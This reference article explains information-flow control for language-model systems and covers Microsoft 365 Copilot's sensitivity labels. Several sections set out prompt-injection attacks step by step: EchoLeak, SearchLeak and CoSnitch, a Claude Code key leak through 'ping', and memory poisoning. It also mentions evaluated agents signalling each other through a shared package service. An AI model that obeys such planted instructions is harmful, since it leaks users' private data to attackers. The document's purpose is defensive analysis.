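# Information-flow control in language-model systems that mix data of different sensitivity

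## Why one shared context takes the strictest label of anything in it

Information-flow control is a branch of computer security that governs where data may go after a program has read it, whereas ordinary access control only determines whether a user or program may open a file. Information-flow control attaches a label to each piece of data, carries the labels along as programs copy and combine the data, and blocks any step that would move information anywhere its label forbids. A label records who may read the data (its confidentiality) or how much its source can be trusted (its integrity). Computer systems for classified military work enforced early versions in the late 1960s, and researchers worked out the mathematics over the following fifteen years.

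Language models pose a new problem for this method. A model generates its output from a single stretch of text called the context, which holds the user's request, the developer's instructions, any documents the surrounding software has fetched, and the results of earlier steps. Suppose the context contains a public price list, a confidential memo and an email from a stranger. Each document has a clear label, but the model's answer does not, because nobody can currently prove which documents shaped it. A system that must give guarantees therefore treats the answer as being as secret as the most secret text in the context and as untrusted as the least trusted text. Much of the research on information-flow control for language models is about working within this assumption, reducing the damage it does, or weakening it.

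### Agents, tool calls and prompt injection

The label on an answer matters most when software acts on the answer. In an agent, a language model carries out a task by choosing and making tool calls, which are requests for ordinary software to run a function such as reading a mailbox or sending a message. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find mentions of an event in recent emails, summarise what happened and save the summary to a file. The software searches the mailbox, puts the messages it finds into the context, and later writes whatever summary the model produces to disk. Every result goes into the same context, and the model generates every later tool call from that context.

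Outsiders can write some of those results. In a prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in data that a model will read, to make the model follow them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by a group from Google, Nvidia, the University of California San Diego and other institutions, describes a typical case. An attacker hid instructions in a code file that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, would open. The agent followed them, reading secret keys from a configuration file and then running `ping`, a network command that looks harmless, with the keys built into the address. Looking up the address was enough to send the keys to the attacker's server. Claude Code asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown places, but `ping` didn't need approval. The paper analyses eleven real attacks on agents in this way and finds a failure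 of secure information flow in every one.

Agents sometimes need to follow instructions they find while working, so a developer cannot simply forbid it. Tool documentation is an instruction from outside, and an agent asked to summarise one software issue may sensibly go on to summarise a second issue that the first depends on. Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish such cases from attacks by where the triggering text came from, which labels are meant to record, and by how much the text changed the task.

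### Labels and their join

*A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) gives the standard mathematical account of labels. It starts with a set of labels and a relation between them, where A → B means that information labeled A may flow to a place labeled B. With two labels, public → confidential holds but confidential → public does not. Denning argues that the relation's properties follow from consistency. Any label must permit flow to itself, since the statement `a := a` moves nothing. If A → B and B → C, then A → C must hold, because otherwise a program could do in two steps what the rules forbid in one. If two labels permit flow in both directions, one of them is redundant.

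The operation that matters most for language models is the join, written A ⊕ B: the least restrictive label that is at least as strict as both A and B. It is the label for anything derived from the two. Put exactly:

- A → A ⊕ B and B → A ⊕ B;
- for any label C, if A → C and B → C, then A ⊕ B → C.

Denning justifies the first condition by pointing out that it would be absurd to allow `c := a + b` but forbid `c := a`, because anyone could get the same result as the second by running the first with `b` set to 0. The second condition keeps the join from being stricter than its sources require. A finite set of labels with a lowest member and a join for every pair forms a lattice, which gives Denning's paper its title.

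The form of the join depends on how a system writes its labels. For the military levels (unclassified, confidential, secret, top secret), it is the higher of the two. In Denning's example of a system with medical, financial and criminal records, a result computed from someone's medical and financial records may go only to a place cleared for both, so the join is the union of the tags. Many modern systems instead write a label as a list of permitted readers. Removing a reader makes a label stricter, so the join of two lists is their intersection, and only a person entitled to read both sources may read the result. When a paper refers to the "union" of labels, the labels are sets of tags, but the operation is still the join.

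The 1976 model assumes that the join depends only on the labels of the inputs, not on the function that combines them. This assumption matters far more for language models than it did for the programs of the time. If a value comes from a function f(a₁, …, aₙ), its label is the join of all n labels, even when f ignores most of its arguments. Denning held that this lost no generality, because a designer who wanted a finer rule for some function could imitate it with a suitable set of separate processes. That works only if the computation can be divided into such processes. Taint tracking, the usual way to apply the model while a system runs, gives each result the join of its inputs' labels, so it becomes less precise as the list of inputs grows.

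### Secrecy, trust and noninterference

David Bell and Leonard LaPadula of the MITRE Corporation formulated the best-known confidentiality rule in 1973, in work for the United States Air Force. Under this rule, a program may not read data above its clearance or write anywhere below the level at which it is working. The second prohibition, "no write down", is less obvious but more useful, because it stops a program with hidden malicious code from copying a secret file into a public one. Denning shows why the two prohibitions suffice when labels stay fixed. Information can pass from a to b through a process p only if a → p and p → b, which together imply a → b.

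Kenneth Biba reversed the confidentiality rule to protect integrity. In his model, a trusted program may not read less trusted data, and a less trusted program may not write to more trusted places. The low-water-mark variant allows such reads but lowers the program's trust level to that of the least trusted data it has read. Similarly, an agent that opens a web page can continue its task, but its later output deserves no more trust than the page. For integrity, "untrusted" is therefore the strictest label, and the join of trusted and untrusted is untrusted. A system can track both confidentiality and integrity by giving each piece of data a label for each and joining the two kinds of label separately.

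Rules about reading and writing are a means. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, defined the end that such rules should serve, which they called noninterference: what one group of users does has no effect on what another group sees. Their test runs as follows. Take any sequence w of commands from all the users of a system. Strike out every command that came from group G, and call what remains P_G(w). Run the system on both sequences. G does not interfere with group G′ if, for every possible w, every user u in G′ sees the same output both times:

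wᵤ = P_G(w)ᵤ

For example, suppose a file does not exist at the start, and the commands that create and change it do not interfere with user u. The file must then continue to appear nonexistent to u, whatever other people do with it. For programs, noninterference usually means that changing the secret inputs never changes what a public observer sees. For a language model that picks its words partly at random, the definition must be extended slightly so that changing the secrets does not change the probabilities of the visible outputs.

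Goguen and Meseguer also complained that flow analysis like Denning's starts from what could flow where, chains those possibilities together, and leaves the analyst with many cases that can never happen. Four decades later, this is still the main objection to labelling a language model's output by everything in its context.

### Flows that copy nothing

Noninterference is demanding because information can travel without anyone copying it. An explicit flow copies or transforms data into an output. An implicit flow reveals information through which action took place. Denning illustrates both with the statement `if a = 0 then b := c`. When a is 0, data moves explicitly from c to b. But anyone who can see whether b changed learns something about a, even when b stays the same. Similarly, an agent might be told to forward the public newsletter only if the mailbox contains a rival's job offer. It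 would send only public text, but the recipient would still learn about the offer.

Taint tracking at run time can miss such flows altogether. Denning takes the demonstration from J. S. Fenton, a Cambridge researcher. Let a be secret and start b and c as public variables, both false:

1. if a is false, set c to true;
2. if c is false, set b to true.

When a is true, step 1 does nothing, so c stays false and public, and step 2 sets b to true based on public data. When a is false, step 1 sets c to true and marks it secret, and step 2 does nothing. Either way, b ends up equal to a but keeps its public label. The tracker misses the leak because it doesn't update labels for an assignment that was skipped, even though the skip reveals the value of a.

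Denning points out that splitting the program between two processes doesn't stop the leak, even if each process's label can only rise. An agent with a notes file can leak information the same way. In one session, it reads confidential mail and writes a note only if the mail mentions no layoffs. A later session starts with an empty context and publishes a routine post only if it finds no note. If the mail mentions layoffs, there is no note, so nothing secret enters the second context and the post goes out with a public label, even though its publication reveals the layoffs. Denning's remedy is to raise the label of every place the first process could have written to, whether or not it wrote there. A compiler can identify those places for a conventional program. Shared storage has already become an unplanned channel between real agents. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recounts how, in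 the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, agents under evaluation in supposedly separate sandboxes communicated through a package service that all of them could write to.

A system that enforced noninterference without exception would be nearly useless. Even a login screen reveals something secret when it rejects a wrong password. Designers therefore allow two kinds of deliberate exception. Declassification lowers a secrecy label, as when an official releases one paragraph of a classified report. Endorsement treats untrusted data as trusted for a stated purpose, as when a user confirms that an agent may follow the installation guide on a particular web page. Bell and LaPadula had exempted certain "trusted subjects" from the ban on writing down. Goguen and Meseguer thought it needlessly dangerous to let a component act without limits, and wanted a precise policy for each exception. How to authorise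 exceptions safely remains an open problem for agents too. For example, a digital signature on documentation establishes who wrote it, but not whether following it is safe.

### The high-water mark

Anyone who applies the join faithfully soon discovers that labels rise and seldom fall. The first system to show this was ADEPT-50, a time-sharing system that the System Development Corporation built for government and military sites on an IBM 360 computer. Weissman (1969), in *Security controls in the ADEPT-50 time-sharing system*, described how it classified new files. Operations staff feared a flood of over-classified files, and security officers feared under-classified ones. ADEPT-50 relied on the observation that people make most new files out of old ones. For each job, the system kept a running record of the highest level A and the full set of special categories C among the files the job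 had opened. At each opening of a file f it applied two updates:

A ← max(A, level of f)

C ← C ∪ categories of f

A new file received the current values of both. Weissman called the record the high-water mark, after the ring that shows how full a bathtub has been. The system printed it on the user's terminal about every hundred lines as a reminder. By his account, the scheme rarely classified a file too low, but it tended to classify files too high when a user created them late in a job, after the mark had had time to rise.

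A common illustration extends the policy by applying the mark to existing files as well. Someone writing a CONFIDENTIAL report looks up a word in an unclassified dictionary, and the dictionary becomes CONFIDENTIAL. A colleague writing a SECRET report checks a spelling, and it becomes SECRET. Then the person who prepares the daily intelligence briefing consults it, and it becomes TOP SECRET. Most of the people who need the dictionary can no longer use it, even though no secret information has been added to it. ADEPT-50 would not have reclassified the dictionary, because it left the classification of existing files unchanged. But Denning noticed that this let a process with top secret clearance write what it had read into an existing file of a lower class.

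Label creep is the steady spread of strict labels until they block most operations. Some papers on language models call it label explosion or taint explosion. It is a security risk as well as an inconvenience. When files are routinely over-classified, people routinely downgrade them to get their work done, and a mistaken or malicious downgrade is hard to spot among the many innocent ones.

An agent's context behaves much like an ADEPT job. Fenton's Data Mark Machine, an abstract design that Denning discusses, offered finer control by raising a process's label when it entered code that depended on a secret and restoring the old label when it left. Another early design, by Leo Rotenberg of MIT, permanently gave a process the join of the labels of everything it had read. Only Rotenberg's treatment suits a context, because a model's output has no visible point at which an earlier document's influence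 ends. The sure way to lower the label is to empty the context and start again, which, as Christodorescu and colleagues remark of a related problem, is secure but discards material the agent may need.

### The worst-case argument

The case for labelling an output with the join of the whole context has four steps.

1. **Any output token may depend on any earlier token.** Current language models compute each new token by a calculation that takes in the entire context before it. System instructions, memos and strangers' emails enter that calculation as one stream. In Denning's terms the model is a single function whose arguments are all the tokens, and the label of its value is the join of all their labels.

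2. **There is no program text from which to prove that a given token did not matter.** For conventional software such a proof is often possible. In 1977 Dorothy and Peter Denning, in *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow*, described a check that a compiler could run on source code to prove that supposedly nonconfidential results never depend on confidential inputs. The check succeeds because the source shows which variables enter which assignments. The code that runs a language model is also a text, and one could put it through the same procedure, but the procedure would return the join of everything, because the arithmetic mixes everything. If an output really is independent of some document, the reason lies in the values of billions of learned numbers, and no known method turns those into a proof. With agents the difficulty doubles. Christodorescu and colleagues observe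 that an agent in effect puts together many programs as it goes, so that an analyst has no fixed program to examine.

3. **An attacker who writes part of the context can choose text that creates the dependence.** A developer might run thousands of tests and find that confidential memos hardly ever affect replies to customers. The tests cover the contexts that the developer thought of, and an attacker is free to look for one outside them. A monitor that rejects forbidden requests 99% of the time, in the example of Christodorescu and colleagues, leaves the remaining 1% open to exploitation.

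4. **A guarantee has to hold for every context that an attacker could bring about.** It must therefore assume the dependence that nobody can rule out.

A security monitor has to treat every answer written with a confidential memo in the context as confidential, because it cannot prove which answers are harmless. Most of them probably reveal nothing about the memo, and a perfectly informed observer could label those public.

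*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes how labels should pass through a language model as an open problem. When a model's input combines several sources, the only available assumption is that the output has the union of the input labels. This immediately leads to label explosion, in which every item is labelled "everything" and the labels no longer help tell items apart. The paper proposes research into measuring how much each input influenced an output, so that a system might drop the labels of inputs that had no influence, but it leaves this to future work.

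Even a model that obeyed no instruction in any email would still use the email as information. A customer who writes that a salesman promised 25% off gives no command, yet the sentence may well change the reply. The group makes a similar point about tool calls, where hostile data can end up in the arguments of a call even though the agent has followed no outside instruction. This is the more basic problem with the usual objection, which is that training models to ignore instructions in documents will stop prompt injection and so keep emails from steering the model. The group concedes that such training substantially reduces the number of successful attacks, but points to a record of persistent attackers getting round every defence of this type, and conjectures that they always will. The argument above needs only the absence of a proof, so it would hold even if that conjecture were false.

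Labeling a context requires deciding what counts as one input. Traditional systems label variables, files or processes, but a context is a run of tokens with no boundaries that settle which ones belong under one label. The group suggests using existing divisions, such as the line between the user's messages and tool results, or the web address a passage came from. Finer labels describe the inputs better and let a system keep a document out of a context. But once two documents are in the same context, the output receives the join of their labels, no matter how finely the system has labeled them.

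### A reply to a customer

Ana works in sales, and a customer has written to ask for a price. She asks an assistant to draft the reply. The assistant gathers three documents of different sensitivity into one context, as office products such as Microsoft 365 Copilot routinely do. For simplicity, we assume Ana's request is public and trusted.

| Text | Permitted readers | Integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Price list | Everyone | Trusted |
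| Discount memo | Ana, Ben | Trusted |
| Customer's email | Ana, the customer | Untrusted |
| **Draft reply (join of the three)** | **Ana** | **Untrusted** |

Only people on all three lists may read the draft. Ben is excluded because he may not read the customer's email, and the customer is excluded because they may not read the memo. The email also makes the draft untrusted. If company policy allows a message to go only to people on its label and requires text sent in the company's name to be trusted, the system blocks the reply for both reasons, even if the model used only two figures copied from the public price list.

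Without the memo, the join of the price list and the email would have Ana and the customer as its readers, so the draft would pass the confidentiality check but still be untrusted. Leaving out the email would restore trust, but it would also remove the question that the reply is meant to answer.

The example also shows the limit of label creep in this kind of assistant. If the assistant opens only documents that Ana may read, her name stays on every list, so the intersection never becomes empty, but it tends to shrink to her alone. After a morning's work, the assistant can tell Ana anything it has found but can't send anything to anyone else.

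Someone has to declassify and endorse the reply before it can be sent, and the label allows only Ana to read it. Even if the draft quotes the list price and nothing from the memo, it may carry an implicit flow, because a customer who asked for a discount and received the list price has learned something about the company's discount rules. A hostile customer could learn more by hiding a line in the email, in white type on a white background, that asks for the closing "Kind regards" if any available document allows more than 20% off, and "Best wishes" otherwise. The closing would then reveal information about the memo. Ana, checking the draft for anything taken from the memo, would approve either version because she would see only public prices and a polite ending.

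## Microsoft 365 Copilot: labelled company documents in an assistant's context

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs, puts many office workers in Ana's position. More than 10,000 businesses had adopted it by mid-2024, according to Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study of one attack on it. Microsoft connected Copilot to a labelling system that companies already used for their documents, so it is a large practical test of what labels do once a language model reads the labelled documents.

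When an employee asks a question, Copilot searches the company's Microsoft data for relevant passages and adds them to the model's context. It can search mailboxes, Teams chats, and documents in SharePoint and OneDrive (Microsoft's shared and personal file stores). According to Microsoft's guidance for administrators, Copilot also uses whatever file is open in an Office program, even one on a USB stick. Every prompt runs with the employee's permissions, so Copilot can't retrieve a file the employee isn't allowed to open. This is ordinary access control, which doesn't restrict where the output goes afterwards.

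Sensitivity labels are meant to address part of this. A company defines labels such as General, Confidential and Highly Confidential, and people or software attach them to files and emails. A label can also encrypt an item and give each reader particular rights over it, including EXTRACT, the right to copy text out. An email marked "Do Not Forward", for example, lets its recipient read the text but not copy it. Copilot treats summarising as a kind of copying, so if a reader has the right to view an item but not to extract from it, Copilot offers a link and no summary.

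Administrators can also use data-loss-prevention rules to stop Copilot from using the content of any file or email that carries a chosen label, although the item may still appear among the answer's citations. Microsoft introduced these rules in November 2024. The version for emails reached customers between June and September 2025, according to a Microsoft notice reproduced in itelio's *Restrict Microsoft 365 Copilot from processing emails with sensitivity labels* (2025). The rules are off by default. They don't cover calendar invitations or emails sent before 2025, and Microsoft says the software can't scan files that users upload with a prompt. They also didn't cover files outside SharePoint and OneDrive, a gap Microsoft planned to start closing in April 2026, as it announced in *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026).

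An exclusion rule like this lowers the join of the input labels by removing an input. When no rule excludes a document, the question is which label the output receives.

### When generated content inherits a label

Microsoft's answer is close to the join. If Copilot uses several files to create new content, the content takes the label with the highest priority among them. In Microsoft's own example, an employee drafts a proposal from a Highly Confidential financial analysis and a Confidential brief on competitors, and the proposal becomes Highly Confidential. If the destination document already has a label, the higher of the two wins, even over one that a person chose by hand:

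new label = max(existing label, labels of all the sources)

Copilot doesn't insert the text when it can't apply the inherited label, perhaps because the destination is read-only or the company hasn't made that label available to the user. This is the sort of restriction that information-flow control calls for.

The rule covers new content in documents better than it covers conversation. Labels do not apply directly to prompts or responses, according to Microsoft's *Classify and protect Copilot content with sensitivity labels*, and the labelling of output varies by program. Copilot Cowork, a related product, shows the highest-priority label of the data used in the chat, which Microsoft describes as a way to educate the user. ADEPT-50 printed its high-water mark on the terminal for much the same reason. The rule seems to have applied to files that Copilot generates only since July 2026, when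 Microsoft's release notes announced the change, according to Collab365's *Copilot-generated files now inherit sensitivity labels* (2026).

Microsoft also lists sources from which no label passes to the output:

| Source | What happens |
|---|---|
| Channel messages, site pages and lists inside a labelled team or site | The items don't take the label of the team or site, so Copilot has nothing to pass on |
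| Teams chats that a label protects | Copilot doesn't recognise the label, and users can copy the text elsewhere |
| Dates, times and recipients of a labelled meeting invitation | The label covers only the body of the invitation |
| Data from outside systems, through plugins and connectors | Copilot Chat doesn't recognise labels or encryption from those systems |
| Files whose encryption users configured themselves or added separately from the label | No inheritance, but Copilot also refuses to send the text to a new item |

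Only the last row is safe by construction. In the others, confidential text can enter the context without a label and leave without one. Microsoft has been reducing the number of these cases. *Sensitivity label inheritance for Teams meeting artifacts* announced an option, due in June 2026, for meeting transcripts to inherit labels. Companies that build their own agents need to write their own rule for labelling output. Microsoft warns that without one, each development team decides separately and the agents label their output inconsistently.

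Even where inheritance works, the inherited label can differ from the join. Administrators rank labels by a priority number, and a higher number only "usually" means a more restrictive label. A single ranking also can't express two labels that restrict different people. Suppose a Legal label admits Ana and Ben and has priority 5, while a Finance label admits Ana and Carla and has priority 6. Ana asks Copilot for a draft based on one document of each kind. The draft takes the Finance label under the documented rule, so Carla can read it even though it contains legal material closed to her. The join would admit only Ana, but Copilot chooses among existing labels, and the company has no label that admits only her.

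Users can also replace an inherited label, or remove it if the company doesn't require one. This lets whoever is writing declassify content at their own discretion, which offers a way out of label creep but leaves the system with no information-flow guarantee.

Channel Agent, an assistant that answers questions inside a Teams channel, departs from the join more openly. It checks that the person asking has the EXTRACT right but doesn't check the other members of the channel, who will see the same answer. Microsoft acknowledges that the agent may therefore summarise a document for people who have no permission to open it. The software warns the person asking about this risk, and administrators can switch the agent off. Under the join, an answer based on the discount memo could go to a channel only if every member were on the memo's list of readers.

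Finally, all these labels concern secrecy. An email from a stranger gets no mark that records how little anyone should trust it.

### Confidential emails that Copilot summarised anyway

In January 2026, Copilot Chat summarised emails marked confidential in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders, even at companies that had set a rule to exclude them. According to ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*, the problem first came to light on 21 January, and Microsoft tracked it as CW1226324. The inbox appears to have been unaffected, although TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* (2026) notes that threads in the two affected folders presumably also contain incoming messages. In its advisory, Microsoft blamed a code issue that let Copilot pick up items from those folders despite their labels. It began rolling out a fix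 in early February and later told ITPro that it had sent a configuration update to customers worldwide.

Microsoft told ITPro that the bug "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see". It said its access controls had stayed intact, but conceded that Copilot should have excluded the emails. The claim about access is plausible, because the users had written the emails themselves. But the reply doesn't address the purpose of the exclusion rule. A company writes such a rule to keep a confidential draft's text out of Copilot's context, even when the user is the draft's author, because from there the text could end up in a document for colleagues or, as researchers had demonstrated the year before, on an attacker's server.

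The emails were labelled correctly, but the software failed to act on the labels. Correct taint tracking would have prevented the failure, but so would a correct version of Microsoft's own rule, so this case is weak evidence that tracking is better. Tracking could have added a second barrier. If the exclusion check had failed but each email's label had stayed attached to its text, the summary would have been labelled confidential too. Ana could have read it, but she could have pasted it only into a document that took the same label.

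This second barrier helps only if it doesn't rely on the code that failed. A single faulty lookup that returned "no label" for everything in Drafts would have defeated both checks. Any label system needs a check on every route by which text can enter the context, and Copilot has many, including mail folders, sites, chats, open files, uploads and connectors. The exclusion of labelled emails had been fully available for only about four months when the fault appeared.

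### Permissions that are wider than anyone intended

Copilot can also reveal a secret while every component works as designed. The Fortune article *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) starts from a comic sketch in which an employee called Brenda asks Copilot to help write her first-quarter goals. Copilot finds a file named "Restructuring Final V3, Don't Share" and suggests that she plan around her job ending in February.

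The fictional Brenda's discovery has a common cause. Copilot shows people only what they have permission to view, but many employees have permission to view far more than anyone intended. John mentions sites shared with a whole company, public links, and group memberships that nobody has reviewed in years. Microsoft lists this oversharing among the most common risks of introducing Copilot and publishes a plan for reducing it.

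It is harder to judge how often real secrets leak this way. Michael Bargury, a co-founder of the security company Zenity, told Fortune that his firm had seen "many cases" in which agents gave employees material information they should not have had. Zenity sells software for policing agents, so he has an interest in the claim, but his explanation is convincing. Companies used to rely on sensitive files being hard to find. An employee might have needed many hours to track down the layoff plan, and few people would have bothered. An assistant removes that protection without any change in permissions, because it answers an ordinary question by searching every file the employee is allowed to open.

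Taint tracking would not have helped Brenda's employer. If the restructuring file's permissions admit everyone, a tracker that uses them as its label records "everyone" as the file's readers. Joining that label with the label of any other public document still gives "everyone", so the tracker correctly lets the answer through to Brenda. A proof of noninterference would also hold, because the system treats the file as public and public data may influence what anyone sees. The actual restriction was the words "Don't Share" in the file's name, which a colleague might respect but no software would enforce.

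All label systems depend in this way on someone having labelled the sources correctly, and propagation spreads any mistake. If Copilot summarises the mislabelled restructuring file and a manager turns the summary into slides, the summary inherits the wrong label from the file, and the slides inherit it from the summary.

Microsoft stores permissions and sensitivity labels separately, which provides one safeguard here. If someone in personnel had labelled the file Highly Confidential and an administrator had excluded that label from Copilot, the text would have stayed out of Brenda's answer even though the site's permissions gave her access. But someone would still have had to recognise the file as sensitive, which is easy to forget when documents are labelled by default. In a demonstration that Microsoft describes, a new document starts as General and becomes Confidential only when its author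 has Copilot draw on a labelled file. A layoff plan typed from scratch would remain General until someone changed the label.

### EchoLeak: an email that nobody had to open

An outsider has no permissions to exploit, but can still supply text. In January 2025 Aim Labs, a security research group, reported to Microsoft an attack that it named EchoLeak. The attacker only had to send an employee an email, as Ravia explained in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (2025). The employee didn't have to open it or click on anything. The attack had four stages:

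1. **Getting in.** The attacker wrote the email as if it gave instructions to its human recipient and never mentioned an AI system, so Microsoft's filter for prompt injections let it pass. The email was long and covered many ordinary topics, such as leave and the training of new staff, which made Copilot more likely to retrieve some part of it.
2. **Meeting private data.** Later the employee asked Copilot about one of those topics. Copilot put part of the email into the same context as internal documents and earlier messages.
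3. **Writing the secret into an address.** Following the email's text, the model placed the most sensitive information it could find inside the web address of an image in its answer. Copilot normally removed outside links and images from answers, but it missed a less common way of writing them.
4. **Getting out.** The employee's browser tried to load the image automatically. Copilot's page accepted images only from approved domains, but one approved Microsoft Teams service would fetch any address it received. By fetching this one, it delivered the secret to the attacker's server.

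The email also asked its reader not to refer to it, so that Copilot's answer would not cite it as a source.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and published an advisory on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711. It reported no evidence that anyone had used the attack against customers. To the best of Ravia's knowledge, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. An exclusion rule for documents with the most sensitive labels would presumably have reduced what an attacker could take by keeping those documents out of the model's context.

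Aim Labs used the term "LLM scope violation" for the underlying problem, in which instructions from an untrusted source make the model use privileged data without the user's consent. The term describes the attacker's goal, but a defence based on it would have to recognise such instructions, and the ones in this attack looked like ordinary business correspondence.

### SearchLeak and CoSnitch: a prompt inside a link

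Two attacks from 2026 delivered the attacker's instructions by another route. The security company Varonis found the first and reported it in *SearchLeak* (2026). The victim clicks a link to a genuine Microsoft address that contains the attacker's instructions where the search terms should be. Copilot's Enterprise Search follows them as though the victim had typed them. Copilot searches the mailbox and writes what it finds into the address of an image. In the demonstration, this was the subject line of an email, which contained a security code. The same method could reach calendar entries and files in SharePoint and OneDrive.

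Copilot's defence against such images took effect only once the answer was complete, but the browser loaded the image while the text was still arriving. Copilot's page would have blocked a request to an unknown domain, so the attack used Bing's image search, which was on the approved list and fetched the attacker's address itself. Microsoft assigned the flaw the number CVE-2026-42824 on 4 June 2026 and rated it critical. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) noted that the numerical scores were lower, at 6.5 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the United States' vulnerability database. Microsoft had patched the flaw by the time Varonis published its report on 15 June. The report described only Varonis's own demonstration and mentioned no real attacks. Two days later, *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft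 Through a Link Click* (2026), a notice from Thailand's national response team, ThaiCERT, warned that phishing protection and web filters might have difficulty detecting the link because it was on a Microsoft domain.

The second attack, described in Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026), affected the consumer product Copilot Personal, not Microsoft 365 Copilot. A link again contained a prompt, and an undocumented setting in the address made Copilot run it as soon as the page loaded. The researchers learned of the setting by repeatedly asking Copilot why automatic execution was impossible. The prompt could collect data from the victim's connected Gmail, Google Drive and calendar accounts, including the full text of emails. It then told Copilot to summarise a web page whose address contained the stolen data. The attack didn't need to get an image past a filter, because Copilot normally fetches web pages.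 Such a request seems only to read the page, but it also sends out the address, as the `ping` command did in the attack on Claude Code.

Varonis reported the CoSnitch flaw in December 2025, and Microsoft released patches on 18 August 2026. Varonis saw no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw. It is listed as CVE-2026-24301 and has a severity score of 8.8, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*.

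### What a correct tracker would have blocked

In all three attacks, the assistant's context contained both text from the attacker and data that the victim could read but the attacker couldn't, and a web request sent that data out. A tracker would compute the request's label from everything in the context. The permitted readers would include the victim and perhaps some colleagues, but not the attacker, so the tracker would block the request without having to determine whether the email was malicious or the address contained a secret. Microsoft's defences relied on recognising a suspicious phrase, a link in a known format or an unapproved domain, and the attackers found a form that each defence missed.

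Copilot already had an inheritance rule similar to the join when EchoLeak appeared, but the rule covered document labels, not the request that loaded an image. To stop these attacks, a tracker would have to treat every outgoing request as a release of information, whether it comes from the browser, Copilot's page-fetching function or a link the user clicks. It would also have to start from the permissions on each email and file, because a tracker that used only sensitivity labels would miss every unlabelled item.

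The destination needs a correct label too. Teams and Bing are Microsoft services, and a company might well list Microsoft as a permitted reader of its data. If the two services were labelled as Microsoft, a tracker would have allowed the requests in EchoLeak and SearchLeak, and the services would have passed the data on. A service that forwards requests to arbitrary addresses must therefore be labelled public, even if its owner is a permitted reader.

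Users sometimes have good reasons to send private data out, so a practical system may let a user's own request declassify it. SearchLeak and CoSnitch also make this difficult, because both attacks put the attacker's prompt where the user's request belongs. A tracker that trusted everything in that position would have accepted the attacker's prompt as the victim's permission. A prompt that arrives inside a link should therefore be labelled untrusted, at least until the user has read and confirmed it.

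Blocking these requests would have removed only an image that nobody had asked for. The employee would still have received the answer, since the employee is on the list of permitted readers. Ana's reply to her customer was a harder case because the purpose of the task was to send the text out.

A confidentiality check would not protect the employee from a false answer, such as a wrong bank account number that Copilot could take from a stranger's email. Reddy and Gujral propose a stricter separation of sources, based on how far the company trusts them. Copilot would build each answer from one tier of sources only and use outside material only when the user asked for it. That would have kept the EchoLeak email away from internal files, and it resembles the rules others have proposed against combining private data, untrusted text and a channel for sending data out. The two researchers worked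 from published accounts and did not reproduce the attack, so their assessment of the defences is theoretical. The separation would also prevent Copilot from comparing a customer's email with the internal price list, which is a large part of what an employee like Ana wants from it.

CoSnitch also included a step that a confidentiality check could not block, because no data left. When a user asked Copilot to summarise a web page, hidden text in the page could write instructions into Copilot's permanent memory, where they influenced every later conversation until the user found and deleted them. Varonis gives the example of a memory entry that makes Copilot describe a known security flaw as harmless. A tracker could catch the problem only if it recorded trust as well as secrecy and stored the label with the memory entry. Every later conversation that loaded the entry would then start out untrusted,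 so a single summarised web page would lower the trust of everything Copilot later wrote for that user.

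## Keeping sensitive and untrusted data apart: the Rule of Two and separate agents

Each attack on Copilot combined an attacker's text, private data and a way to send that data out. A developer who can't tell what a model does with its context can still make sure that an agent never has all three. This is the simplest response to the worst-case assumption, because it prevents data with strict labels from being combined, but it rules out many tasks that people want agents to do.

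### The lethal trifecta

Simon Willison, in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), gave the dangerous combination its name. Willison is the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection". He warned against combining tools that together give an agent:

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, which means any text or image that an attacker could control;
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry data out.

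An attacker can use prompt injection to steal data from an agent with all three, and it is easy to combine them by accident. A mailbox supplies two, since its contents are private and anyone can write to it. Loading an image or offering the user a link can supply the third. Willison also gives the example of GitHub's official connector for agents, which had all three. It could read private code repositories and public issues, which anyone may file, and it could create pull requests (proposed changes to code) that exposed what it had read.

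Suppliers usually fixed such flaws by blocking the route by which data could leave, but users who connect tools from several suppliers have nobody to do this for them. Willison told these users to avoid the combination entirely and not to rely on products that claim to detect attacks. In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere published evidence for this view. They attacked twelve published defences, adjusting each attack until it worked. They got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero (Willison, 2025, *New prompt injection papers*).

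### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turned the warning into a design rule. Meta borrowed the form from the developers of Chromium, the open-source browser on which Google Chrome is based. Their rule dates from 2019 and tells programmers to combine no more than two of untrustworthy input, an unsafe programming language and high privilege, as Willison (2025) noted in *Chromium Docs*. Meta's version lists three properties of an agent:

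- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- **B:** it can have access to sensitive systems or private data;
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

Until someone finds a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injections, Meta holds that an agent should have at most two of these three properties within one session. If a task needs all three without starting a new session, with a fresh context, the agent shouldn't run on its own. At a minimum, it needs a person's approval or "another reliable means of validation".

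Meta illustrates the rule with Email-Bot, a hypothetical assistant that reads a user's mail and sends replies. An attacker sends it a spam message with instructions to collect the contents of the inbox and forward them to the attacker. The developer can stop this by letting the bot read mail only from trusted senders, or by letting it send only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft. Running the bot without access to real private data would also stop the attack, but then the bot couldn't manage anyone's inbox.

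### Both rules in terms of labels

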